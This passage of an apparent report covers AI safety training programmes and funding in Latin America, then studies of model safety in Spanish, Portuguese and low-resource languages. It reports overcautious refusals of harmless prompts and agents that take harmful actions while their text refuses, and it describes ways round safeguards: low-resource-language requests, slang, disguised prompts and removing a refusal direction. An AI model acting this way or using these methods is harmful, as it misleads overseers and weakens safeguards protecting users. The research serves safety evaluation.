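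The placements are good evidence that BAISH attracts people whom outside organisations consider capable, but weak evidence that its training led to them. A student willing to spend every Friday afternoon studying AI safety might have applied to the same programmes anyway. The directors' jobs are even harder to interpret, because running BAISH gave them experience and contacts that an ordinary course participant would not get.

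AISAR's organisers could gather better evidence by ranking applicants for the second edition. Two years later, they could compare the careers of the lowest-ranked applicants they accepted with those of the highest-ranked applicants they rejected. Both groups would have started with similar ability and motivation, so a large difference would suggest that the scholarship had an effect. With only 15 places the comparison would be rough, but it would be more useful to funders than another list of successful members.

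### Grants that cannot pay salaries

BAISH's appeal lists $15,000 from BlueDot, $12,500 from Coefficient Giving and $6,000 from Kairos. The total, $33,500, is less than half of AISAR's grant. BAISH reported that its funding covered only everyday expenses and that its contracts did not allow spending on salaries. It had recently hired a part-time operations lead and some community managers, and paid them with money donated by the directors.

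The restriction leaves volunteers to recruit teachers, answer applicants and raise more money in their spare time, though it may look prudent to a funder because a small grant for food and rooms creates no lasting commitment. Organisers' time was also a problem in Colombia. *Running the Bogota Hub*, an organiser's account of an Apart event that attracted 179 applicants, identifies it as the main limit, ahead of both talent and money.

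BAISH was seeking $27,000 to employ a full-time community lead and a half-time operations lead for six months, at a full-time rate of $3,000 a month. With $45,000 in total, it would also hire a full-time governance lead. The appeal lists a $27,000 grant from grantmaking.ai, but it is unclear whether BAISH has received it. Even if it has, six months is a short contract for an experienced person who would have to leave another job.

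### Work abroad or at home?

People who want to reduce catastrophic risk have a strong reason to leave Argentina. The companies that build frontier models are abroad, and so are most of the teams that test those models before release and most of the people who could supervise a beginner. A researcher in London or San Francisco might find a dangerous fault in time for the developer to fix it. Where researchers live matters little if the aim is to prevent a global catastrophe. BAISH accepts this reasoning and aims to prepare people for useful jobs "be it locally or abroad".

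The main objection is that a region whose trained people leave never gains senior mentors. If each AISAR mentor can supervise two scholars, the first edition needed three mentors and the second will need eight. If the best scholars leave after every edition, the programme will have to keep relying on the same few academics and on video calls with foreigners. BAISH already names shortages of senior people and volunteer time as its two main limits.

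The careers of AISAR's organisers suggest that people who leave Argentina can still help develop AI safety there. Martinez Suñé took part in PIBBSS's international AI safety fellowship in 2024. According to PIBBSS, this led directly to a postdoctoral offer from a leading university and to his work to start the Argentine scholarship. Arcuschin, who has a doctorate from UBA, joined MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, before organising AISAR. Both brought back knowledge and contacts they might not have gained in Buenos Aires. However, these two are visible because they helped at home, and nobody has counted the people who left and didn't help.

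Whether a member should go abroad also depends on the work. Someone with an offer to test unreleased models for biological risks should probably take it, because no employer in Argentina can provide that access. But a researcher studying AI judges can do much of the work from Buenos Aires with commercial models, as the debate researchers did. BAISH would be wrong to discourage members from going abroad, or to treat a foreign job as the natural end of its training.

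Few members have a real choice, because Buenos Aires currently has almost no paid posts in the field. The state is unlikely to create them soon, because no Argentine body is clearly in charge of AI. The university is more promising, because a lecturer with a secure job can teach a course on AI safety for years without foundation funding. Sergio Abriola, a BAISH adviser and assistant professor in UBA's computing department, designed a course on the safety of general AI systems (Abriola (2024), *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety*).

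Funders who want more mentors in the region could pay for similar posts. At BAISH's proposed rate, a full-time senior researcher would cost $108,000 for three years, $31,000 more than the grant for AISAR. The post could give someone returning from abroad a job, and the researcher could supervise several groups of scholars. This looks like a better use of the next large grant than adding scholarships.

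### A planned think tank and a regional network

BAISH hopes to create some local policy jobs too. Its larger budget would fund a governance lead to develop a think tank, which would advise Argentine politicians and do technical research on AI governance. The think tank's advisers would include Luis Enrique Urtubey, who directs CEGIA. In mid-2026 the think tank was still a plan, and the extra $18,000 in the larger budget would pay for one person for six months.

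One person could still help a Congress that has dozens of AI bills and little specialist advice, for example by writing a short explanation of what a bill's audit requirement would involve and which public body could carry out the audits. Winning legislators' trust would take much longer than six months. BAISH members' prize-winning work on a superintelligence moratorium shows that they can find loopholes in a policy, but they may not know how a bill gets through an Argentine committee. They could learn this from CETyS or CELE. The think tank would also have to be open about its donors, because politicians may reasonably ask why foreign foundations are paying for its advice.

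Sprejer and others launched the Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) in June 2025, after finding that local efforts were often isolated and short of money. The network set out to connect researchers across the region, support careers, raise awareness and help local groups work together. It promised a public map and database of people and organisations, career guides, and support for organisers starting new groups. BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* records 64 people at the online launch.

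The network's website lists nine board members: four from Brazil, two from Colombia and one each from Argentina, Chile and Ecuador. Two other members are from Mexico (LANAIS). BAISH reports that LANAIS maintains a directory of experts and works in Spanish, Portuguese and English, which could help people who don't meet BAISH's English requirement.

Three of the board members, Sprejer, Fernando Avalos and Augusto Bernardi, wrote the paper on combining AI judges. This is the kind of cooperation LANAIS wants to encourage, but all three were also affiliated with Apart Research, which may have brought them together. A directory is a sensible first product for a network of volunteers because it costs little and can help a student in Quito find a supervisor in São Paulo. It will only work if someone keeps it up to date and the supervisors it lists have time to take on students.

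## Short training programmes in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia

Organisers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia have tried a camp of about a week, an eight-week fellowship and a weekend hackathon. These formats are shorter than that of BAISH, which works with the same students in Buenos Aires for months at a time. Most of the known funding for AI safety training in the region from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, went to the camp and the fellowship, both of which have closed. The hackathon's Bogotá site cost less than two student places at the camp.

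### Condor Camp

Condor Camp brought Brazilian university students together to learn about existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. It later concentrated on AI. The third camp, held in Mexico City from 10 to 15 February 2024, offered classes on governance and on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), career panels and individual sessions with specialists. Students also planned projects to finish at home. After the camp, they could attend a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to the main private donors to AI safety.

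Seven of the 17 places for Brazilians went to scholarship students at one school of applied mathematics, according to FGV's *Condor Camp*. The director of a Rio student group that Condor's organisers supported reports in *1 year update on impactRIO* that 11 members applied and five got in. Choosing young mathematicians makes sense for technical research, but few of them were likely to go on to draft regulations in a ministry.

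The organisers reported in a funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, that 4% of alumni had positions in AI safety, 23% had done some safety research and 25% were helping to build communities. If all three camps had about 17 students, 4% would be two people. The application gives two examples, a research assistant at the governance centre GovAI and a fellow at SPAR, a mentoring programme.

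These figures come from surveys taken six months after the third camp and a year after the second, which 70% of alumni answered. People who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply. At the latest camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it. But students with mathematics scholarships usually have other opportunities, and few people can judge what they would have done instead.

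José Pedro Faustino, a student at the University of São Paulo, first heard of AI safety at Condor Camp. According to *Contributors*, a page of researchers' biographies, he then received a grant to study deep learning and taught a course for other alumni. Two more alumni wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, and started a class on it at FGV. That class may be the camp's most lasting result if it is still running.

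The organisers do not appear to have published the cost of a Brazilian camp. The closest figure is for a seven-day edition in South Africa in November 2024, which they put at $61,004 for 24 participants, or about $2,540 each. The items they list add up to about $66,400, so the real cost may be nearer $2,770 each. The list does not include the core team's salaries.

Condor Camp received much larger grants. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a first grant of $301,197, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $652,465 in 2024. The combined $953,662 would have paid for about 15 camps at the South African price. The organisers ran far fewer, so unless much of the money went unspent, it presumably paid for salaries, alumni projects and other courses. Outsiders can't calculate the cost per new researcher without accounts.

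In the South African surveys, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to 8 over the week-long camp, while the number who worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. A week of good teaching can make students more confident but also show them how few paid jobs there are.

By mid-2026 Condor Camp had closed, apparently without a public explanation. One team member had left before the South African camp. The organisers had sought $25,000 from donors for it, and a Manifund ledger shows a project donation of only $656. Neither event explains the closure, because Condor had already committed $50,000 of its own money and the camp went ahead.

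Alumni who returned to Brazil had little AI safety work to join. The Rio group's director could list only about five Brazilians working full time on AI safety in 2024. That year, the group's university objected to its existence and temporarily stopped supporting it, after what the director describes as a failure to get authorisation from the right people. Students cannot easily continue in the field if no nearby professor will supervise them.

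### The AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City

The AI Futures Fellowship was designed for people ready to do a research project. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (Aristizábal and Fernandez, July 2023) invited students and early-career researchers from any country to spend January and February 2024 in Mexico City. The Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university, hosted the fellowship. Applicants did not need machine learning experience.

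Each fellow agreed on a project with a mentor, who gave about an hour a week and received $1,000. Most fellows would write a research report, though they could instead study a subject such as the governance of computing power and summarise what they learned. Eight weeks is long enough to discover that a question is badly framed and choose a better one, which is difficult in a one-week camp.

Open Philanthropy recommended $390,155 to Angela Aristizábal for a global research programme at ITAM on catastrophic risks from AI. The organisers do not seem to have published the number of fellows, the fellows' reports or information about their later careers. The main office had workspace for about 17 people. If the grant paid for a single edition with 17 fellows, each place cost about $23,000, roughly nine times as much as one at the South African camp. The organisers may have meant the grant to cover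 later editions too, which would lower the figure.

Some Mexicans questioned whom the programme was for after the organisers offered to share their office in Condesa, an expensive district, with other groups. In the comments on *Coworking space in Mexico City*, members of the local effective altruism community objected to the cost and the area's gentrification, and cited online reviews alleging that the venue treated Mexicans badly. One commenter complained that the organisers had posted only in English. This person had also asked students at ITAM about the fellowship and found that some had never heard of it.

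Aristizábal replied that the fellowship was a university programme with a global focus and was never meant to build a Mexican community. She added that she and Fernandez were Colombian and that most of the ITAM staff who worked with them were Mexican. She also said that she and Fernandez had subsidised visitors from poorer countries and had heard of no discrimination at the venue. Her reply is a fair defence of the fellowship on its own terms, but it also means that a grant to a Mexican university was not primarily an investment in Mexican expertise.

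The fellowship has since closed too and, as with Condor Camp, the reason is unclear. The organisers had hoped to keep the office for future editions and had offered to share it. They later updated their post to withdraw the offer, writing only that their plans were "changing quickly".

### The groups that came afterwards

Newer groups serve similar students, although none is known to have taken over the older programmes' staff or money. AI Safety Brazil covers topics from biased algorithms to catastrophic risk. AI Safety Colombia worked with ML4Good, a training network that began in France, on a free ten-day bootcamp in April 2025. The bootcamp included building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch and training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Participants needed some coding experience.

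Carreras con Impacto, a mentoring programme for Spanish speakers, also contributed to the Colombian group. Its students spend at least ten hours a week for 14 weeks turning a question about a catastrophic risk into a report. One of them, Fernando Avalos, reproduced a published interpretability study and co-founded Colombia's AI safety initiative, according to *Carreras con Impacto*. Avalos, who has since died, also sat on the board of LANAIS. His career suggests that one capable person can matter more to a small field than how a programme's students do on average.

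AI Safety México is the most active of the Mexican groups. *AI-Safety Mexico* describes its pilot survey of students, professors and researchers in Yucatán. Respondents broadly supported regulation and a specialised AI safety agency. In June 2026 the group also ran the Mérida and Guadalajara sites of a hackathon that Apart Research organised across Latin America, Africa and Asia.

The Mexican sites were cheap because universities and a state innovation centre in Jalisco provided free rooms. AI Safety México reports that 65 people attended, three of them online, at a cost of about $35 each. They submitted 19 projects, including a test of whether Mexican slang gets around a model's safeguards. No participant had published or done research on AI safety before, and many arrived expecting to build a product. The organisers learned this in a three-hour practice session on the first day, early enough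 for mentors to steer teams towards research questions.

### A weekend in Bogotá

Apart's hackathon gave teams 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. AI Safety Colombia's site in Bogotá had the best results of the 17 sites. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) describes how he organised the Bogotá site with six weeks to prepare alongside a full-time job. He is a political scientist and had never attended a hackathon before.

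Gelves received 179 applications for about 40 places. He asked each applicant which problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and gave priority to those who already knew something about AI safety. He accepted around 60 people, expecting some to drop out, and 33 arrived on the Friday. By the end of the weekend, 25 of them had submitted 11 reports. Most had never done AI safety research.

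The Bogotá teams won two prizes and two honourable mentions, 4 of the 13 awards Apart gave among 216 submissions. One prize went to a dataset of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. The other went to a study of which steps in a model's reasoning lead it to a socially biased answer. The honourable mentions went to a paper on why models refuse less often when they work as agents and to a test of bias in transitional justice cases, which deal with crimes committed during a conflict.

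Prize counts overstate the Latin American sites' performance, because Apart reserved three of the six prizes for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. The Latin American sites produced 45 projects, the Asian ones 52 and the African ones 32, or one prize for every 15 projects in Latin America, 26 in Asia and 32 in Africa. But the regional quota does not explain Bogotá's place in Apart's internal rankings, where three of its 11 reports were in the top 5% worldwide and six were in the top 20%.

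Selection explains some of the difference in results between the two events. AI Safety México aimed its event at beginners and does not mention turning anyone away, while Gelves accepted about a third of his applicants. One of the 19 projects from AI Safety México's event reached the top 20%, and four reached the top half, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. The two events also had different purposes, and the comparison does not show that people learned more at Gelves's.

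Gelves spent about $3,430, or $104 per attendee and about $310 per report. Nearly half went on food. Apart paid about $3,030 of the total. These figures exclude Gelves's own time and the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart covered separately. Counting his time as six weeks of half-time work, at the $3,000 a month that BAISH proposes for a full-time organiser, would raise the cost to about $5,500, or $500 per report. That is still cheap for a first attempt at research, though a weekend report is far from a finished paper.

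| | Condor Camp | AI Futures Fellowship | Bogotá hackathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About a week | Eight weeks | A weekend |
| Intended participants | Brazilian university students | Students and early-career researchers from any country | Applicants with a specific project in mind |
| Number | 17 Brazilian places at the third camp | Unpublished; office for about 17 | 33 |
| Known cost | About $2,540 each in South Africa, without core salaries | Grant of $390,155 | $104 each, without central costs or the organiser's time |
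| Main evidence of results | Alumni surveys, a student-run class | No published results found | 11 reports, four recognitions |
| Position in 2026 | Closed | Closed | Local group active, run by volunteers |

It is too early to know whether the weekend changed anyone's career. Of the 33 people who came on the Friday, 16 answered Apart's later survey, and 14 of those said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves himself advises treating the result with caution. A better test would be to ask all 33 again in mid-2027 what they are working on.

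### Was organiser time the limit?

Gelves concludes that his lack of time held the Bogotá group back, rather than a shortage of talent or money. Newcomers produced good work, plenty of people applied, and the event cost little. But he did the outreach and mentoring at night and at weekends, and could not keep up with participants who wanted to continue afterwards. He has since arranged a reunion and individual meetings, and is discussing a research group on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted.

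His account is convincing about beginners but less so about experienced people, who were in short supply. Most of Colombia's top technical specialists in the field live abroad, so the strongest technical mentors took part only online, and teams told him they needed more help in person. He also ran the event largely alone because he had not found an experienced co-director. When he handed the opening talk to an early-career volunteer, it went badly, and the event may have lost some participants as a result.

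Participants had to use their own mobile data and pay for their own computing, but a lack of money did not limit the weekend itself. It does limit what comes next, and Gelves's solution is a grant that would let him do the work full time. Organisers who are short of time usually have no salary, as at BAISH.

Gelves spent about $330 on AI tools, mostly on coding agents that rebuilt the group's website, found online communities to contact and drafted messages. The agents probably saved him weeks, but they are less useful for persuading a professor to supervise a student or noticing that a discouraged participant is about to leave. Whether people stay in the field depends on those tasks.

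### What the funding adds up to

Open Philanthropy's safety grants in the region total more than the roughly $800,000 given in an unofficial mid-2026 estimate, since the two Condor Camp grants alone exceed that amount. The funder's published records include three other clearly relevant grants. Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto* lists one of $189,000, and Good Ventures records another for the AISAR scholarship in Buenos Aires.

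| Programme | Recommended grants |
|---|---|
| Condor Camp | $953,662 |
| Research programme at ITAM | $390,155 |
| Carreras con Impacto | $189,000 |
| AI Safety Argentina (AISAR) | $77,000 |
| Total | $1,609,817 |

The total is about twice that estimate. It could be higher, because Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* lists another $110,000 for policy work in both the EU and Latin America. A stricter count would be lower, because the ITAM fellowship was open to applicants worldwide, Carreras con Impacto also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and Condor spent some of its money in South Africa.

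About 83% of the $1.6 million, or $1.3 million, went to Condor Camp and ITAM, the two programmes that have closed. The money still has lasting benefits, since alumni keep their skills and some now teach others, but it created no permanent post or laboratory in the region. At BAISH's proposed rate, the same $1.3 million would have paid one organiser for more than 35 years, or a team of seven for five years.

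The sum is also small by the funder's standards. Open Philanthropy recommended $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, whose online courses BAISH and the Rio group adapted. This is sixteen times the total for all four Latin American programmes. Latin Americans also benefit from this grant because they can take BlueDot's courses, but these do not give them a local supervisor or employer.

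### When one donor disappears

Relying on one foreign donor is risky because the money can stop for reasons unrelated to the work. The best-known case is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's charitable Future Fund had started that February and planned to give away at least $100 million in a year. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September, as Fortune (2022) reported.

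The Future Fund's regranting programme sponsored a residency in Mexico City, announced in *Mexico EA Fellowship* (2022), to connect Latin Americans with the international effective altruism movement. The residency opened on 1 November, days before FTX failed. It ran its full three months and cost about $332,600, according to *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship*. But the organisers cancelled all their community events in the city, because effective altruism groups in much of the world had stopped outreach after the FTX scandal. Mexicans who were not residents therefore lost much of what the programme had promised them.

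FTX's collapse did damage beyond its own grants. A planned pandemic-detection programme in Guatemala had depended on expected FTX funding. A Brazilian who worked on Condor Camp wrote in 2023 that other grantmakers also slowed their funding, and that some organisers had moved on by the time it resumed because they could not afford months without an income. Professors in several countries, including Brazil and Mexico, reportedly warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult.

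One participant argued that the residency's budget could instead have employed eight Latin American community builders for a year, at $40,000 each. An organiser replied that there was enough money for both when the grant was made. That was true in early 2022, but it is a poor guide to spending now. If a donor fails, a community builder with a year's salary has time to look for another donor, whereas a three-month residency leaves little behind.

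Having several donors does not always solve this. One of BAISH's donors, BlueDot, depends heavily on another, Coefficient Giving, so a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could end funding from both. AI Safety México thanks Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropic organisation, for helping to bring the hackathon to Mexico. Support from a donor outside effective altruism would reduce the danger of another shock like FTX's collapse, but not the dependence on the United States.

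### Whose agenda?

The other risk is that a programme serves its donor's priorities more than the region's, or that people believe it does. Open Philanthropy, based in San Francisco, classifies most of these grants under its own goal of building capacity to reduce global catastrophic risks. A Brazilian university or ministry may reasonably hesitate to attach its name to a programme funded almost entirely by one foreign movement.

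Donors do not appear to dictate what participants study. Apart paid for most of the Bogotá event, but Gelves proposed one of its subjects, autonomous weapons, and two of the four recognised projects dealt with the legacy of Colombia's armed conflict or its continuing violence. Donors have more influence over which programmes exist. In the dispute over the Mexico City office, one critic recalled that Mexicans had proposed a similar shared workspace a year earlier without getting approval. Others in the community felt that international teams' proposals were routinely chosen over local ones.

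Defenders of foreign funding usually argue that no local funder has offered any money. Science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research, but none has an identifiable budget for AI safety, so most of these programmes would have no funding if they turned down American grants. This is a good reason to accept the grants, but it does not resolve the Mexican critics' complaint that the money should be shared more fairly.

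Local institutions have contributed in kind, for example by providing free rooms in Mérida and Guadalajara. A foreign donor could build on this by funding a university post on condition that the university later takes over the salary. Science councils could also list AI model testing as an eligible subject in their existing calls for AI research, which would cost them nothing extra and give Latin American researchers a funder at home.

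## Testing AI models in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages

Latin American researchers have tested how AI models behave in Spanish and Portuguese, sometimes with local public money. Testing in these languages is useful because developers mostly use English to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and this training does not carry over reliably to other languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review. As early as 2023, researchers showed that GPT-4 would answer harmful requests in languages with little text online after refusing the same requests in English.

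### Why refusals weaken in other languages

Some refusals seem to depend on English wording. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 by having it complete neutral sentences about different groups of people. The model refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili. The sentences were harmless, so the English refusals were mistakes, probably triggered by the names of the groups. A safeguard that reacts to English words could also miss a harmful request in another language.

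A model may also answer a harmful request even when its internal activity distinguishes that request from harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for this in three small open models. They averaged each model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a "harmfulness direction", *v*. A new request *x* gets the score *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*, where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal activity at the end of the request. A high score means the activity resembles the pattern for harmful requests.

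When the researchers removed this direction, the models refused far less often, which suggests the direction helps cause refusals. Harmful requests in languages with little text online, such as Amharic and Khmer, still scored higher than harmless ones. But they scored lower than harmful requests in widely used languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

This finding suggests a fix that needs few examples. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of six such languages to adjust the models' internal activity. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on ChatGPT.

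Sometimes a model gives a harmless answer because it does not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but that low measured harm in Yoruba often came from poor comprehension. Such a model could become more dangerous as its Yoruba improves.

### How large are the gaps?

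The gap for Spanish is small. Aziz and colleagues tested each model on 572 harmful requests per language, and the table gives the percentage each model refused.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 94.2 | 87.9 |
| Average of six languages with little online text | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |

Spanish scores four or five points below English in each model. The researchers translated the requests with Google Translate and used an AI judge that tended to overcount refusals, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than today's frontier models. The study did not include Portuguese.

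The newest evidence on Portuguese comes from *Lumen-bench* (2026), by researchers at Tropic AI and Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that develops Portuguese language models. The researchers tested both what models write and what they do when they can use software tools. They wrote 108 scenarios in Portuguese and ran them in five languages on 30 models, under six kinds of social pressure and two sets of standing instructions, for 194,400 trials.

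Models took harmful actions more often in Portuguese than in English when told to behave ethically, and more often in Spanish than in English under neutral instructions. Only Hindi had more harmful actions than English in both conditions, so the disadvantage for Latin American users seems real but inconsistent. The human check on the AI judge was also limited, with one Portuguese-speaking author labelling 83 responses.

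*Lumen-bench* also exposes a weakness in ordinary refusal tests. In 8.57% of cases with a substantive tool call, the model took a harmful action while its text refused or objected. A test based only on the text would count many of these responses as safe.

Developers can train a model directly in Portuguese to refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model that scored 97.2% on a safety test of 218 requests and gave a harmful answer to only one. The model also refused 9.2% of harmless requests.

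No study appears to have measured how often AI models refuse harmful requests in Quechua, Guaraní, Nahuatl or any other Indigenous language of Latin America. The results for African languages suggest that models may also fail to refuse such requests in these languages, but they can't be used to predict a particular model's refusal rate, because models differ too much. In Amharic, Gemma refused 72.7% of harmful requests and Qwen only 4.4%.

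### MiJaBench and unequal refusals

A model's average safety score in one language can hide differences in how well it protects different groups. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents MiJaBench, a benchmark built at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil to test whether a model that refuses to write hate speech about one minority also refuses for another. It has 43,961 prompts, of which 25,981 are in English and cover 13 groups, and 17,980 are in Portuguese and cover nine. There are 16 groups in total because some appear in both languages.

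An AI model wrote the prompts from existing collections of hate speech and disguised them to get around safeguards. The team used separate English and Portuguese collections because translation can lose local meaning. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), which describes the Portuguese collection, gives the example of an American stereotype about Black people and watermelon that makes little sense in Portuguese.

The researchers ran the prompts on 14 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Three AI judges labelled each of the 615,454 responses as safe or harmful, and the majority label was used. This label matched the human one for 90.5% of the 2,112 responses that people had also labelled. The judges were not fully independent, because one was also among the models tested and another had written the prompts.

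In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 150 of 200 harmful requests about group A and 110 of 200 similar requests about group B.

- Refusal rate for group A: 150 ÷ 200 = 75%
- Refusal rate for group B: 110 ÷ 200 = 55%
- Gap: 75 − 55 = 20 percentage points

With so few requests, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points either way. MiJaBench has about 2,000 prompts per group in each language, which would cut the margin to about three points.

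Refusal rates within a single model differed by as much as 42 percentage points between groups. The next table shows how many percentage points each group's rate was above or below the average across the models.

| Target of the request | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
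| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The groups rank in a similar order in both languages, but the gap between Black people and people with disabilities is about 20 points in English and nine in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models have learned the emphases of American public debate, and that these have less effect in Portuguese. This is plausible, but the English and Portuguese prompts came from different sources, which could explain part of the difference.

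Larger models were not fairer. The largest Qwen model refused 16% of the English prompts overall, compared with about 2% for the smallest, but it refused 31% of those about Black people and only 8% of those about people with physical disabilities. A Llama model with one billion parameters did better overall, refusing 36%.

The team then trained this small Llama model on examples of good refusals, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its refusal rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%, so the training carried over to them. But MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The retrained model may have become more cautious about everything. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, found this kind of excessive caution in one model, which refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

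### SESGO and Latin American stereotypes

A model can also do harm without receiving a harmful request, for example by assuming that a migrant committed a crime. *SESGO* (Spanish for "bias"; Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) tested models for such stereotypes in Spanish. Three of its four authors were at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, and two of those three were also at the Colombian company Quantil. The fourth was at New York University.

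The benchmark has 4,156 prompts about race, gender, class and migrants. The team wrote 2,514 of them around Latin American sayings and social media messages and adapted the other 1,642 from BBQ, an American test. Each prompt describes a situation and asks which of two people fits a good or bad description. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is that there is not enough information, and a second version adds the missing facts.

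The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. They combined accuracy with the direction of the errors in one score:

bias score = ±√[(1 − accuracy)² + (*F*<sub>T</sub> − *F*<sub>O</sub>)²]

Here *F*<sub>T</sub> is the share of answers with errors that harm the disadvantaged group, and *F*<sub>O</sub> is the share with errors that harm the other group. Zero is a perfect score, and a positive score means the errors mainly harm the disadvantaged group.

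On ambiguous questions, Llama scored 0.69 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.11. These figures follow the paper's text, because the captions for its two sets of results appear to be swapped. All six models did worst on questions about migrants. GPT-4o mini scored 0.51 on those questions but no more than 0.07 on race, gender or class. The team found BBQ's questions about nationality too American to adapt, so simply translating that test would have missed the category where the models did worst.

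The comparison between languages is less clear. On ambiguous questions that existed in both languages, four of the six models scored worse in Spanish, although Robles and colleagues count three in the paper's text. When the questions included the missing facts, all six scored better in Spanish. They conclude that bias training designed for English does not transfer effectively to Spanish, but their results support this only for ambiguous questions.

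The score can also be misleading. When the matched Spanish questions included the missing facts, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored −0.229, which looks like bias against the more advantaged group. But almost all of that score came from its 77% accuracy, since its errors against the two groups differed by only 1.2 points. Regulators should look at accuracy and the direction of errors separately.

SESGO's multiple-choice answers may also not predict what a model writes in a long conversation, and its prompts treat a varied region largely as one culture. The SESGO paper recommends that users or specialists in Latin American studies check the prompts. Newer models have replaced the commercial ones that SESGO and MiJaBench tested, so the two benchmarks are now more useful as methods than as guides to current products.

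### Passing an examination is not a safety test

Most tests from the region measure ability. Brazilian researchers have built benchmarks from university entrance exams (ENEM and BLUEX), the bar exam (OAB-Bench) and medical exams. Other researchers test translation into Indigenous languages or, like the team behind Latam-GPT, regional knowledge. A high score can help a law firm choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the model would help a client forge evidence, which a more capable model might do more convincingly.

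Ability tests still matter for safety research because a model's refusal rate in Quechua, for example, means little if the model cannot understand the question. Existing test collections are not much help. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, had no results for Latin America's Indigenous languages. It estimated that less than a quarter of its Spanish datasets came from the region.

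Safety testing also has gaps. Spanish has no refusal benchmark as large as MiJaBench. In Portuguese, MiJaBench covers only hate speech. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026) has a wider range of 939 harmful requests, but they are human-corrected machine translations from English into European Portuguese. Neither MiJaBench nor SESGO tests whether a model would help a novice with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and publishing such a test would be risky.

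### Has anyone used the results?

No frontier developer or government is known to have used MiJaBench or SESGO to change a model or decide whether to buy one. The closest case is Maritaca AI, a developer that helped create *Lumen-bench*. Brito and colleagues published their data and code, so a company could be using them without saying so.

Governments have run their own multilingual tests without Latin American participation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and elsewhere tested two models in ten languages, but not Spanish or Portuguese. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and literal translation of the prompts was inadequate. The judging AI model's assessments differed from people's on more than 5% of responses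 in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later joint exercise that tested AI agents in nine languages, again with no Latin American participant. Kenya's participation shows that a country can take part without having a frontier developer, and Kiswahili was among the languages in the earlier of the two exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises and finds none after July 2025.

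### Is local testing the region's best contribution?

Supporters of local testing argue that Latin Americans can do it best because it requires native command of the languages and an understanding of local prejudice. Such testing is also affordable. A Brazilian science ministry programme funded Brito's team through a grant for a project on digital humans. A research fund on inequality at Los Andes supported SESGO, and Quantil gave the SESGO team time for the work. Neither team needed access to an unreleased model.

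The main objection is that developers can pay for the same work by hiring native speakers and fixing the problems they find before release. This objection is strong for Spanish and Portuguese, which have hundreds of millions of speakers and large markets. Testing models in regional languages is also not unique to Latin America. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested models in Southeast Asian languages and found that safe responses became less common in culturally specific situations.

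But a developer that can commission a test may not do so, or may not publish a bad result. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Robles and colleagues quote, acknowledged that the model's safety measures were "mostly designed, built, and tested primarily in English". Outsiders can also choose questions that a developer would not think of, as the SESGO team did with migrants. Independence and local knowledge are therefore a better argument for local testing than language skills alone.

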